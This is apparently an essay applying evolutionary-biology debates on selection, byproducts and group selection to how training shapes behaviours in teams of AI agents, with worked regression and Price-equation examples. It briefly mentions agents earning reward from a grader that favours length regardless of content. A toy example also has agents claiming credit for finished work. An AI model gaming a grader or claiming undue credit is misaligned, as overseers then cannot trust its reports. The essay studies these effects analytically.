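The long messages that come with "be thorough" could have a similar history. At first they don't help the team. Then a new teammate learns to search them for the names of failed tests, and longer messages begin to raise the reward. From then on, training favors length for this effect, and length is a co-opted byproduct. If the senders later learn to put the failed tests at the top, Gould and Vrba would call that arrangement a *secondary adaptation*, because selection shaped it for the new use. An observer who saw only the finished team might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude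 that the messages first became long to report failed tests.

*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, argues that the term "exaptation" confuses more than it clarifies. Penguins' wings are modified from wings once used for flight, and according to the post, a change of function doesn't require a new term. This is a fair point about wings, since selection has been reshaping them throughout. It is weaker for traits that began with no function, and Gould and Vrba said they would not have written their paper if every exaptation had started as an adaptation for something else. For AI agents, how a behavior arose matters more than whether we call it an exaptation. Developers who save copies of the weights throughout training can check whether messages grew longer before any teammate used the extra text. Biologists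 usually have to infer such a sequence from fossils and living relatives.

### The reply that some spandrels were designed

Critics of Gould and Lewontin have used the cathedral example to argue against them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that a dome on arches needs something in the corners, but that builders could have filled them with something other than smooth triangular surfaces. He thought they chose these surfaces largely for their appearance, which would make the surfaces part of the design. Robert Mark, who wrote about the engineering of historic buildings, replied that Dennett had underestimated the structural reasons for the choice.

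Similar disputes arise in biology. Gould and Lewontin treated the human chin as the result of two regions of the jaw growing at different rates, and warned against explaining it as a separate object with its own purpose. James Pampush argued in 2015 that selection had played a part in the chin's evolution, based on how fast it evolved. The biologist John Maynard Smith thought Gould and Lewontin's criticism had been healthy because it forced biologists to provide evidence for their stories, but he still considered adaptation the core of the subject.

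Dennett's reply is especially strong for AI systems, because somebody chose their design. In Avalon-M1, all the agents run on the same weights, so two agents that have read the same text have identical tendencies. With respect to training, this similarity is a spandrel. But suppose the developers of a similar system had tried both shared and separate weights, and kept shared weights because similar agents understood each other's messages more easily. The developers' own feedback loop would then have selected for the similarity. Whether a trait is a spandrel can therefore depend on which loop we mean. Developers may instead share weights because one model is cheaper to train than eight, in which case the similarity is a byproduct in both loops. An alternative design shows only that the developers could have chosen differently. Records of their comparisons may show why they chose as they did.

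### Covariance and regression with eight agents

*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), by the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, offered a more quantitative response to the complaint about storytelling by proposing ways to measure selection from data on individuals' traits and success. Two of their measures correspond roughly to Sober's two terms, though the second does so only under conditions that often don't hold.

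In a hypothetical example, each of eight agents earns a payoff of 1, plus 1 more if it checks its results. Message length does not affect the payoff.

| Number of agents | Checks results | Writes long messages | Payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | No | No | 1 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 2 |
| 1 | No | Yes | 1 |

The first measure is the *covariance* between a trait and success. Each agent scores 1 if it has the trait and 0 if not. For each agent, we multiply its score minus the average score by its payoff minus the average payoff, and the covariance is the average of these products. Half the agents check and half write long messages, so the average score for each trait is 0.5, and the average payoff is 1.5. For checking, the product is 0.25 for every agent, so the covariance is 0.25. For long messages, it is 0.25 for six agents and $-0.25$ for the other two, so the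 covariance is 0.125.

Both covariances are positive, so there is selection of both traits. The four agents that write long messages earn 1.75 on average, compared with 1.25 for the four that don't.

The second measure is the *partial regression coefficient*, which estimates how much success changes with one trait while the other measured traits stay fixed. Let $C$ stand for checking, $L$ for long messages and $w$ for payoff. The coefficients $\beta_C$ and $\beta_L$ satisfy

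$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,C)=\beta_C\,\mathrm{Var}(C)+\beta_L\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,L),$$
$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,L)=\beta_C\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,L)+\beta_L\,\mathrm{Var}(L).$$

Each trait has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between the two traits is 0.125. The equations become $0.25 = 0.25\beta_C + 0.125\beta_L$ and $0.125 = 0.125\beta_C + 0.25\beta_L$, which give $\beta_C=1$ and $\beta_L=0$. Long messages covary with payoff only because they are associated with checking. The table also shows this, since every agent that checks earns 2 and every agent that doesn't earns 1, whatever the length of its messages. Without the two agents that have only one of the traits, the traits would always occur together, and the equations would have no unique solution.

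Biologists usually divide each individual's success by the population average so that they can compare different populations. Dividing by 1.5 changes the coefficients to about 0.67 and 0, which leaves the conclusion unchanged. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) recounts how Lande and Arnold demonstrated their method on insects found alive or dead along the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. The coefficient for wing length was $-0.74$, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 74% fall in relative survival, with the other measured traits held fixed.

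### How the regression can mislead

A regression can control only for measured traits. If the developer in the example recorded message length but not checking, the coefficient for long messages would be $0.125/0.25=0.5$, and length would appear to help. Adding more variables reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Agents with easy tasks may score higher and have more time to write, so if nobody records task difficulty, long messages will again look useful.

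Biologists have the same problem with physical condition, since a healthy male bird may both grow a long tail and attract many mates even if females ignore tails. *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* (1987), by Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw, lists unmeasured factors among the main difficulties with Lande and Arnold's method. Svensson reports that Mitchell-Olds and Shaw regarded a coefficient as a provisional hypothesis that needed testing by experiment. Malte Andersson had already done such an experiment on long-tailed widowbirds, cutting and gluing feathers to shorten some males' tails and lengthen others'. The males with longer tails mated more, so in this species tail length itself affects mating success.

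The regression can also be wrong in the opposite way, giving a coefficient of zero to a trait that does matter. Suppose writing a long message makes an agent notice gaps in its work, which leads it to check. The eight agents' data could still be the same, with three of the four long writers checking and one of the other four. Long messages would then raise the payoff by making a check more likely, so there would be selection for them. But the regression holds checking fixed, which hides this effect. Svensson points out more generally that Lande and Arnold's method treats traits as acting side by side, when one may act through another. To find out whether long messages lead the agents to check, the developer could limit the length of messages and see whether the agents still check.

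### Copying whole agents and adjusting single tendencies

Lande and Arnold separated selection from inheritance. Their measures describe which individuals do better within a generation, and the effect on the next generation depends on what gets passed on. The same payoffs for the eight agents can therefore have quite different effects in different feedback loops.

Suppose first that a program copies whole agents in proportion to their payoffs. The long-message writers earned 7 of the total payoff of 12, so their share of the population rises from 50% to about 58%. If the process continues without new variation, their share rises to 65%, then 69%, and approaches 75%. It levels off there because eventually everyone checks, and among agents that check, the writers and non-writers of long messages multiply equally fast. The habit of writing long messages has spread by hitchhiking, although it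 never affected anyone's payoff.

Copying only the best agent leaves more to chance. Four agents tie for the highest payoff, 2, and three of them write long messages. If the program picks one of the four at random and replaces the other seven agents with copies of it, there is a 75% chance that all eight will write long messages from then on and a 25% chance that none will. If a developer instead edits all eight prompts to include an instruction to check results, the share of agents that write long messages stays at 50%, provided the instruction doesn't affect length.

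When a program copies whole teams, even an agent that contributed nothing can be copied because its teammates did well. Mixing members from different teams between rounds of copying would break up some of these combinations, much as sexual reproduction separates genes. An agent that did well only because of its teammates would then sometimes have to work without them.

A policy-gradient update acts on single tendencies instead. Suppose that in a situation with observation $o$, the expected reward is $\bar R(o)$ whichever action $a$ the agent chooses. Leaving out the learning rate, that choice contributes on average

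$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\!\left[(R-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)\mid o\right]
&=(\bar R(o)-b)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)\\
&=(\bar R(o)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid o)=0.
\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, the reward term comes out of the sum because it is the same for every action, which requires that the baseline $b$ not depend on the action either. The second line uses the fact that a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. The probabilities of all the actions add to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. If an agent has a single weight and writes a long message 80% of the time, the gradient term is 0.2 when it writes one and $-0.8$ when it doesn't, so the average is $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$.

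The result also covers the easy tasks that biased the regression. An agent that can see that a task is easy may write more on easy tasks, so its long messages will tend to occur in successful runs. But once it has seen that a task is easy, its short messages do just as well, so the pushes cancel. The result no longer applies if writing a long message makes the agent more likely to check afterwards, because the message then affects the reward. It also doesn't apply to the parts of a bundled action. If the agent can only choose between checking with a long message and not checking with a short one, the update strengthens the whole combination.

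A behavior can drift even when its average update is zero, because real training uses a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of writing a long message and gets a reward of 1 in 40% of runs, whatever it writes. With a learning rate of 0.1, a baseline of 0.4 and an update after each run, the weight that sets this chance typically moves up or down by about 0.025 per run. These random steps accumulate, and after 400 runs the weight is typically about 0.5 from its starting value, which puts the chance of a long message at about 62% or 38%. If the developer trains many such agents separately, some will become more likely to write long messages and others less likely. Averaging each update over a large batch of runs makes the steps smaller.

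Shared weights can push a useless tendency consistently in one direction. Suppose action $a$ in situation $o$ earns a reward that leads to an update. To a first approximation, the same update changes the log probability of another action $a'$ in another situation $o'$ by

$$\eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid o').$$

The dot between the gradients denotes their dot product, which is positive when weight changes that favor one action also tend to favor the other. Suppose users reward long reports, while the length of notes to teammates doesn't affect the reward. If one weight controls both and training on the reports raises it from 0 to 2, the chance of a long note rises from 50% to 88%, along with the chance of a long report. If each has its own weight, the chance of a long note stays at 50% on average. Real networks fall between these extremes.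 If long notes began to slow the team down, training would start to discourage them, and how much the notes could shorten without shortening the reports would depend on how well the network's weights distinguish writing notes from writing reports.

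## Separating traits that always occur together

The regression on the eight agents could separate checking from long messages only because two agents had one trait without the other. If the traits had always occurred together, the payoffs would have fitted either explanation. Sober reads *What Darwin Got Wrong*, the 2010 book by Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, as claiming that when two traits are inseparable, there is no fact about which one natural selection favored, rather than a fact we can't know. By the same reasoning, it could never be true that training favored a team's checking but not the long messages that always came with it.

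### The argument, premise by premise

Two traits are *coextensive* in a population if exactly the same individuals have both, as with pumping blood and making thumping noises. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Sober reconstructs the argument for two coextensive traits, T and T*, like this:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals are true, such as "if the traits had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not".
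2. If those counterfactuals are true, either natural selection is an agent with intentions or there are laws about selection for traits.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

The conclusion is that there cannot be selection for T but not for T*.

The mention of intentions in the second premise goes back to Fodor's 2007 essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, in the London Review of Books. A cathedral with a dome on arches always has spandrels, so we can't tell from the presence of both which one the building was designed to have. Fodor thought the architect's plan settles this, because the architect wanted the arches to hold up the dome. Breeders also have plans, and we can ask them what they are breeding for, but nature has no plans. Fodor asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their environment, and he doubted that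 we could answer this with any version of Darwin's theory.

Sober accepts the first and third premises. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini defend the fourth by pointing out that whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the organism and its surroundings. For example, some animals do better by being big and others by being small. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and every star, but there are still laws of gravity, which just have to allow for many variables.

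His example of such a law in biology is Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a generation has 60 males and 40 females, who produce 120 young. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male has two young and the average female has three. A parent that produces only daughters can then expect 50% more grandchildren than one that produces only sons. If males and females mate at random and take the same resources to raise, a surplus of males always creates selection for producing daughters. We can also use the model to work out what would have happened with a surplus of females. Sober thinks models like Fisher's are mathematical truths when stated carefully, so a critic might refuse to call them laws. In that case, counterfactuals don't need laws to support them, and the second premise is false. If mathematical truths can be laws, the fourth premise is false.

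The averaged policy-gradient update for an agent that either sends a message or stays silent is a model of this type, because we can also use it to work out what would have happened if messaging had brought no more reward than silence.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argue that a law about selection would have to describe what all cases of it have in common. They compare selection to getting rich, which has no general theory because people get rich through inheritance, talent, robbery or luck. In his 2008 paper, Sober agrees that selection for an even sex ratio and selection for altruism have little in common, but he replies that a theory can describe many separate circumstances that each produce selection. Physics has separate laws for how gravity and electrical forces arise, but a single set of laws for what any force does to a moving body. Evolutionary theory similarly has *source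 laws*, which describe what makes a trait advantageous, and *consequence laws*, which describe how traits spread given their advantages. When a program copied the eight agents in proportion to payoff, for example, we could calculate the spread of long messages from the payoffs alone, whatever had caused them. We can therefore apply a consequence law knowing only that there was selection *of* a trait.

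The book also argues, more briefly and without appealing to laws, that selection can't be sensitive to what would have happened in some other world because it is a causal process in the actual world. Sober replies with the example of a woman who slips on a banana and falls. "Slipping made her fall" may imply that she would not have fallen if she had not slipped, but it is still a statement about what actually happened to her.

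### Whiskey, ice and knocked-out genes

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that science can tell causes from correlates. If scotch on the rocks makes you tipsy, they say, you can find out why by drinking scotch without ice and then plain ice water. Sober thinks this concession defeats their argument, because "selection for" is a causal term. Selection for pumping blood means that pumping blood caused organisms to survive and reproduce better, and biologists investigate such claims in the same way as the drinker. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that some mechanism must lead from a trait's causing success to selection for that trait. Sober replies that no mechanism is possible or necessary, since the two are the same thing by definition.

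When the philosopher Samir Okasha reviewed their book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini called his account of it a "really egregious misreading", in a reply that the blog Why Evolution Is True quotes in *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an "egregious misreading"* (2010). They denied having said that there is no basis for distinguishing the traits selected for from the "free-riders" that accompany them. In a recorded conversation with Sober that year, Fodor said the book's main thesis was that there can't be a *theory* of selection for traits. But Sober quotes the book as stating that "natural selection cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits". On either reading, they accept that one of two coextensive traits may cause success while the other doesn't, which is all we need to apply Sober's distinction to AI.

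Geneticists have a more precise version of the whiskey test. If two genes always occur together in a wild population, they can disable, or "knock out", the first gene in some laboratory animals, the second in others, and both in a third group. An AI developer can do something similar. Suppose that in her records, the teams that check their work are exactly the teams that send long messages. They succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for teams that do neither. At least four explanations fit these figures, and they predict different results for teams with only one of the traits:

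| What raises the success rate | Both | Checking only | Long messages only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Long messages | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| The two combined | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Either one | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The records contain only the "both" and "neither" columns, each of which has the same entry in every row. The middle columns distinguish all four explanations. The last row shows why geneticists also knock out both genes. In that case, a developer who removed checking from some teams and long messages from others would see no loss in either group, and might conclude that neither trait matters. Sober mentions this kind of redundancy, which philosophers call *overdetermination*, as a difficulty for the simple idea that an effect would not have occurred without its cause.

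### Does a written reward function settle the matter?

An AI developer is more like a breeder than like nature, because she has a purpose and has written at least part of it into a *reward function*, the code that calculates the reward. It might therefore seem that Fodor's problem doesn't arise for AI, and that we can find out what training selected for by reading the code.

Fodor describes an experiment in which breeders selected silver foxes for tameness over about forty years. The foxes became tamer but also developed floppy ears, short curly tails and patches of white. We know from the breeders' plan that the criterion was tameness and not curly tails, but we don't know what made a particular fox meet it. One fox might have let people approach because it felt little fear, and another because it was slow to react. If slow foxes passed the test because they were slow, there was selection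 for slowness too, although no breeder wanted it.

We can write the reward of a coding team as

$$R=g(y),\qquad y=h(b,e).$$

Here $y$ is the finished program, $b$ is everything the agents did, and $e$ is everything else that affected the result, such as the difficulty of the task. The developer writes $g$, which might be the share of tests the program passes, but not $h$, which describes how the agents' behavior turns into a program. Selection for messaging depends on both $g$ and $h$. Suppose in one training setup the tester reads the coder's messages, and teams that send them pass 80% of the tests instead of 50%. In another setup, a software fault deletes the messages before the tester reads them, and all teams pass 50%. The reward function is the same in both setups, but there is selection for messaging only in the first.

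The code is more informative when the reward depends directly on the behavior, as in the system that rewards agents for sharing information. Even then, the reward function may not measure what its author intended. A developer may want clear messages and use a language model to grade them for clarity. If the grader gives higher marks to longer messages regardless of content, training will select for length, because the agents' weights change in response to the marks and not the developer's intention.

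### How finely to describe a behavior

A team of agents could share information, send long messages and raise the reward all at once. It isn't obvious whether someone who says that training selected for one of these traits must deny that it selected for the other two.

Philosophers have long argued about a similar case in frogs. A leopard frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, which in the philosophers' simplified example are usually flies. Some philosophers hold that what the frog's visual system represents depends on what there was selection for detecting, which could be flies, food or moving dark spots. Several of them tried to choose among these with counterfactuals like those Sober uses for his toy. They argued that frogs would not have evolved to snap at dark spots if the spots had not been flies, and that frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles if flies had looked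 like that. They concluded that the frog's visual system must represent flies.

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes how the philosophers Goode and Griffiths attacked this reasoning in 1995 by taking it one step further. If flies had not been good for frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was. On that reasoning, the frog's visual system must represent "fitness-enhancing things". Artiga adds that, by the same argument, so must every other animal's. Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to treat descriptions at different levels of explanation as rivals. A polar bear's thick coat is both warm and heavy, and we can sensibly ask whether there was selection for its warmth or its weight. But it makes no sense to ask whether there was selection for its warmth or for its enhancing fitness, because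 warmth is how the coat enhances fitness. Similarly, they saw no conflict between ecologists talking about flies and neuroanatomists talking about moving dark spots.

Artiga accepts that some descriptions can't compete with each other. If a toy let only red balls through, there would be selection both for being red and for having a color. No test could separate the two, because a red ball must have a color. But he thinks warmth and fitness can be separated, because a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, as it might be in a hot climate. Flies, food and dark spots can also occur without one another.

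Artiga thinks the frog argument fails for a different reason. Sober's method is to change one possible cause, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the same result would follow. This separates causes from non-causes, but the fly's being food and its being a moving dark spot both helped cause the frog's success. The argument also requires imagining frogs with a different visual system, which changes the result along with the cause. On this argument, what frogs represent today would depend on whether other animals with the same nutrients are poisonous or too fast to catch, which seems irrelevant. Artiga admits that "fitness-enhancing" is an awkward example, since philosophers disagree about what sort of property fitness is.

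If he is right, Goode and Griffiths misdescribed the relation between warmth and fitness. But their practical advice still holds, because nobody has to choose between two descriptions when both pick out causes. The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave similar advice in a letter about Fodor's essay. In their account, a change in some bears' DNA altered their proteins, which made their fur paler, which hid them from their prey. Nobody needs to decide which of these steps selection was "for". Selection would not have been for being born on a Thursday, however, even if all the successful bears had been, because the day of their birth played no part in their success.

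Two other letters discussed whiteness and matching. The philosopher Tim Lewens proposed dyeing polar bears green. If they did just as well, this would be evidence that their fur had spread because it was warm, not because it was white. If they did worse, both whiteness and matching would have mattered, and he saw no harm in saying so, since polar bears match the snow by being white. Simon Blackburn, also a philosopher, thought we can go further by looking at animals that change color with the seasons, such as mountain hares. Matching the background helps in every season, but being white helps only when the background is white. Lewens's dye removes both properties at once, so separating them requires a change of background.

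In the AI case, a developer can separate length from information in the same way. Suppose a team's 200-word messages give it a success rate of 80%. The developer replaces them with 50-word summaries that contain the same facts, and the rate stays at 80%. She then sends 200 words of filler, and it falls to 50%. Since the facts help and the extra length doesn't, "the agents share information" is a better account of what the messages do than "the agents send long messages", although the agents may have needed 200 words because they write badly.

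The descriptions "the agents share information" and "the agents report failed tests" are related more like having a color and being red. An agent can't report a failed test without sharing information, so no experiment could remove the sharing and keep the report. Both descriptions can be correct. The narrower one is better for predicting what this team will do next, while the broader one makes it easier to compare the team with others that share different facts.

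"The agents raise the reward" is a poor answer for another reason. Sharing information and raising the reward are separate properties by Artiga's standard, because a message may arrive too late to raise the reward. But the reward is how we measure success in training, so saying that there was selection for raising the reward amounts to saying that raising the reward raised the reward. This would be true of any behavior that training has favored, just as "fitness-enhancing" would be true of anything that an animal benefits from detecting.

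### Lewens on the two meanings of selection

Lewens (2010), in *The natures of selection*, criticizes Sober's own use of "selection". Sober describes selection as a force that acts on populations alongside others such as mutation and drift. Lewens argues that Sober sometimes equates this force with variation in fitness and sometimes with selection for properties. To show that the two differ, Lewens uses Sober's comparison of fitness to life expectancy. Life expectancy sums up everything that affects how long someone is likely to live, so two groups can differ in life expectancy even if the trait that defines them has no effect on survival.

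In the 1,000 training runs from the first example of messaging teams, heavy messagers succeeded more often, but only because they tended to have larger teams. Selection acted on messaging if "selection" means variation in success, but not if it means selection for the properties that caused success. Saying "selection of" or "selection for" each time removes this ambiguity.

Lewens's second complaint, which is harder to avoid, is that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population contribute to its fitness and which are just luck. Suppose some teams run on faster computers and finish before the deadline more often. Those teams had a higher expected reward if we count the computer as part of a team's circumstances, but if we count the assignment of computers as chance, they had the same expected reward as the others and were lucky. Lewens also points to selection against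 variation in the number of offspring. Imagine one type that doubles every generation and another that either triples or stays the same size, with equal probability. Both double on average, but over many generations the second grows by a factor of only about 1.73 (the square root of 3) per generation. Chance itself puts the second type at a disadvantage, which makes it hard to separate selection from drift.

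Lewens concludes that every account of the nature of selection is arbitrary. An experiment on AI agents can still show that messages raise the reward under stated conditions. But anyone who claims that a behavior spread by selection and not by chance should define what they count as chance.

### Five tests for AI teams

The experiments below all involve changing something and observing the result, but they answer different questions. Only the first can be done without further training.

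| Test | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the behavior and measure the reward | Does it help the team now? |
| Break its correlation with another trait and retrain | Does it spread without the other trait? |
| Cut its effect off from the reward and retrain | Does it spread because of that effect? |
| Replace the reward with noise and retrain | Does it spread even when nothing rewards success? |
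| Rerun from saved checkpoints | When did it begin to help, and how much was chance? |

The developer can remove the behavior by blocking a trained team's messages, then compare the team's reward with and without them. If the reward falls, the team now depends on something about the messages, but not necessarily on their content. An agent that has never seen an empty inbox may stop working when its inbox is empty. To check whether the content matters, she can deliver messages from an unrelated run, which look normal but contain the wrong facts.

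Removing a trait after training shows whether it is useful now, not why it became common. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) illustrate the difference in *Sex and Death* with the human appendix. They say it is an adaptation because it once housed bacteria that helped our ancestors digest cellulose, though we no longer need it for this. A team's messages may likewise have once been useful and no longer be. Or they may have started as a byproduct and become useful later, so that removing them would lower the reward even though their usefulness doesn't explain how they first became common.

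If large teams and heavy messaging always go together, the developer can fix the team size at four and train again from the start. If heavy messaging still develops, growth in team size can't be the explanation. If it doesn't, messaging may have depended on size, or messages may help only large teams. She could test the second possibility by fixing the size at eight.

A policy chooses partly at random, so existing training records may already contain runs in which one trait appears without the other, but there are often too few to show which trait matters. Suppose that checking raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, that long messages have no effect, and that 10 of 1,000 runs have only one of the two traits, about five runs for each. There is nearly a one-in-four chance that the long-message runs succeed at least as often as the checking runs. Traits that depend on the same weights are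 harder to separate. The developer may have to give each trait its own network, and she is then studying a different kind of agent.

A developer can test whether an effect explains a trait by cutting off that effect. The test of Cohen's consequence law delays every message until teammates can no longer act on it, so the receivers don't benefit but the senders still spend time on messages. If messages become frequent anyway, their effect on teammates doesn't explain the increase, but they could still be useful in another way. For example, a sender may write down its plan and reread it later. To rule this out, the developer would also have to hide an agent's own messages from it. Each version of the test concerns one effect, so she needs to decide beforehand which effects are plausible.

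The developer can shuffle the rewards among runs, so that a successful team may receive a failed team's score. The rewards keep their usual range and average but no longer depend on what the agents did. Any change in behavior must then come from drift or from the training program itself, which may, for instance, treat long and short outputs differently. Repeating this training several times gives her a baseline. If messages roughly double under both the real and the shuffled rewards, she has little reason to think that success contributed to the increase.

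A difference from the shuffled-reward baseline doesn't establish selection *for* the behavior. Shuffled rewards don't favor larger teams, so messages that are only a byproduct of team size won't increase either. The test can rule out drift as the whole explanation, but not hitchhiking.

**Rerunning from checkpoints.** A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training. The developer can repeat the removal test on each checkpoint to find out when messages began to raise the reward. Suppose messages became common between updates 200 and 400, but removing them makes no difference to the reward until update 600. Then their effect on the reward can hardly explain why they became common, though it may explain why they stayed common.

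She can also restart training several times from update 200 with different random choices. If messages become common in 19 of 20 reruns, the state of the team at update 200 made this likely. If they become common in only nine, chance played a large part in the original result. She can also block the messages' effect from update 200 in some reruns and from update 600 in others, to test whether that effect was needed for messages to become common, to stay common, or both.

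Sober notes that experiments on living organisms concern present populations, while many claims about selection concern past ones. Checkpoints reduce this gap for AI, because the developer can experiment on the team as it was. If messages fail to spread in 20 reruns that remove their effect on teammates, that is strong evidence about why they spread the first time. But each rerun is a new sequence of events, so the original run may have been an exception.

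## Individual selection with group-level effects

Teams of careful agents might succeed more often than other teams only because they contain more careful agents, each of which would do equally well in any team. Their greater success therefore does not show that training selected for careful teams.

Sober (1984) made this point with an example about height, which Okasha (2004) discusses in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*. Suppose tall organisms have more offspring than short ones, and organisms of the same height do equally well whatever group they live in. Groups with a higher average height will still do better. Most biologists would deny that this is group selection, because individual heights alone are enough to predict how the population will change.

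Okasha later called this kind of effect a *cross-level byproduct*, meaning apparent selection at one level that results from selection at another. The biologist George Williams had described it in 1966 as a "fortuitous group benefit". Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, recall his contrast between a herd of fast deer and a fast herd of deer. A herd of fast deer escapes predators because each deer runs fast, while a fast herd would need some organization of its own that helps its members escape, such as posting lookouts.

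### The Price equation and contextual analysis

Group selection once seemed vague to many biologists, partly because it had little mathematics behind it. Sober (2008), in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, credits George Price with changing this by finding an equation that divides the change in a trait's frequency into one part for groups and another for individuals. The equation persuaded W. D. Hamilton, who had been wary of group selection because it lacked a mathematical foundation.

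The equation works for AI agents too. Suppose a program copies agents in proportion to their payoffs, and all teams are the same size. For agent $i$ in team $j$, let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent has a certain habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_{ij}$ be its payoff. $Z_j$ is the share of team $j$ that has the habit, and $W_j$ is the team's average payoff. Across all the agents, $\bar z$ is the share with the habit and $\bar w$ is the average payoff. If the copies are exact, one round of copying changes the share by $\Delta\bar z$, where

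$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(W_j,Z_j)+\mathrm{E}_j\big[\mathrm{Cov}_i(w_{ij},z_{ij})\big].$$

The first term on the right is the covariance between a team's share and its average payoff. The second is the covariance between habit and payoff within each team, averaged over the teams ($\mathrm{E}_j$ denotes this average). Price and Hamilton interpreted the first term as group selection and the second as individual selection.

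This example has three teams of two agents. Both agents have the habit in the first team, one has it in the second, and neither has it in the third. In case A, an agent's payoff is 2 if it has the habit and 1 if it doesn't. In case B, its payoff is 1 plus the share of its team that has the habit.

| Team | Who has the habit | Payoffs in case A | Payoffs in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both agents | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
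| 2 | One agent | 2 with the habit, 1 without | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| 3 | Neither agent | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The team averages are 2, 1.5 and 1 in both cases, and the shares are 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each team's deviations from the two means gives 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so the between-team covariance is 1/6 in both cases. The habit varies only within team 2. In case A, that team's covariance is 1/4, so the average over the three teams is 1/12. In case B, the two partners earn the same, so the within-team term is 0.

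The Price equation therefore attributes two thirds of the change in case A to group selection, even though an agent with the habit earns 2 in any team it joins. The equation correctly predicts how far the habit spreads, from 50% of the agents to about 67% in case A and 61% in case B, but it is a mistake to read its first term as the effect of the group. In Sober's more extreme example, one group of zebras contains only fast animals and another only slow ones, so all the variation lies between the groups. The equation's term for individual selection is then zero, even if speed helps only the fast zebra itself.

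*Contextual analysis* is a regression method from the social sciences, which the biologists Heisler and Damuth recommended for this problem in 1987. It treats the team's share as a second trait of every agent:

$$w_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1 z_{ij}+\beta_2 Z_j+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the payoff that the regression doesn't explain. The coefficient $\beta_1$ estimates how much an agent's own habit adds to its payoff when the team's share stays fixed. The coefficient $\beta_2$ estimates how much an agent would gain if its team's share went from 0 to 1 while its own habit stayed fixed. This is the regression for correlated traits again, with the team's share as one of the traits.

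In the example, $z_{ij}$ has a variance of 1/4, $Z_j$ has a variance of 1/6, and the covariance between them is also 1/6. The coefficients therefore satisfy

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij},z_{ij})=\tfrac14\beta_1+\tfrac16\beta_2,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij},Z_j)=\tfrac16\beta_1+\tfrac16\beta_2.$$

In case A, the left-hand sides are 1/4 and 1/6, so $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0$. In case B, both are 1/6, so $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=1$. Substituting the regression into Price's equation for the whole population gives another way to divide the change:

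$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\beta_1\mathrm{Var}(z_{ij})+\beta_2\mathrm{Var}(Z_j).$$

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Price equation, between teams | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Price equation, within teams | 1/12 | 0 |
| Contextual analysis, own habit | 1/4 | 0 |
| Contextual analysis, team's share | 0 | 1/6 |

Both methods give the same total in each case, but only contextual analysis limits group selection to case B, where the team's share affects payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, contextual analysis has become the most widely used method in experiments and field studies of selection at several levels.

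In case B, the coefficient for an agent's own habit is zero, but an agent that takes up the habit still gains. It raises the share in its own team by a half, which raises its payoff by 0.5, and the regression attributes this gain to the team's share. An alternative called the *neighbor approach* uses the share among an agent's teammates, excluding the agent itself. Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, gives the conversion for groups of $n$ members. The coefficient for the agent's own habit becomes $\beta_1+\beta_2/n$, and the one for its teammates' share becomes $\beta_2(n-1)/n$. In case B, both are 0.5. The neighbor approach is probably the more natural description for a developer deciding whether to change one agent.

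Contextual analysis also depends on the mixed team. Without team 2, it could not separate the effect of an agent's habit from the effect of its team's share, because the two would always vary together. Even with a mixed team, Okasha regards a nonzero $\beta_2$ as necessary but not sufficient for group selection.

### Soft selection and the two meanings of group selection

Contextual analysis also has a problem case, *soft selection*, in which every group has the same total output and its members compete for shares of it. Suppose each team of two has 3 points to divide, and the habit is claiming credit for finished work. If both agents claim credit, or neither does, each gets 1.5 points. In a mixed team, the agent that claims credit gets 2 points and its partner gets 1.

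All the teams do equally well, so in the Price equation the between-team term is 0 and competition within teams accounts for the whole change, 1/12. Contextual analysis, with coefficients $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=-1$, splits the same change into 1/4 for individual selection and $-1/6$ for group selection. The group term is negative because any agent does worse with a partner that claims credit.

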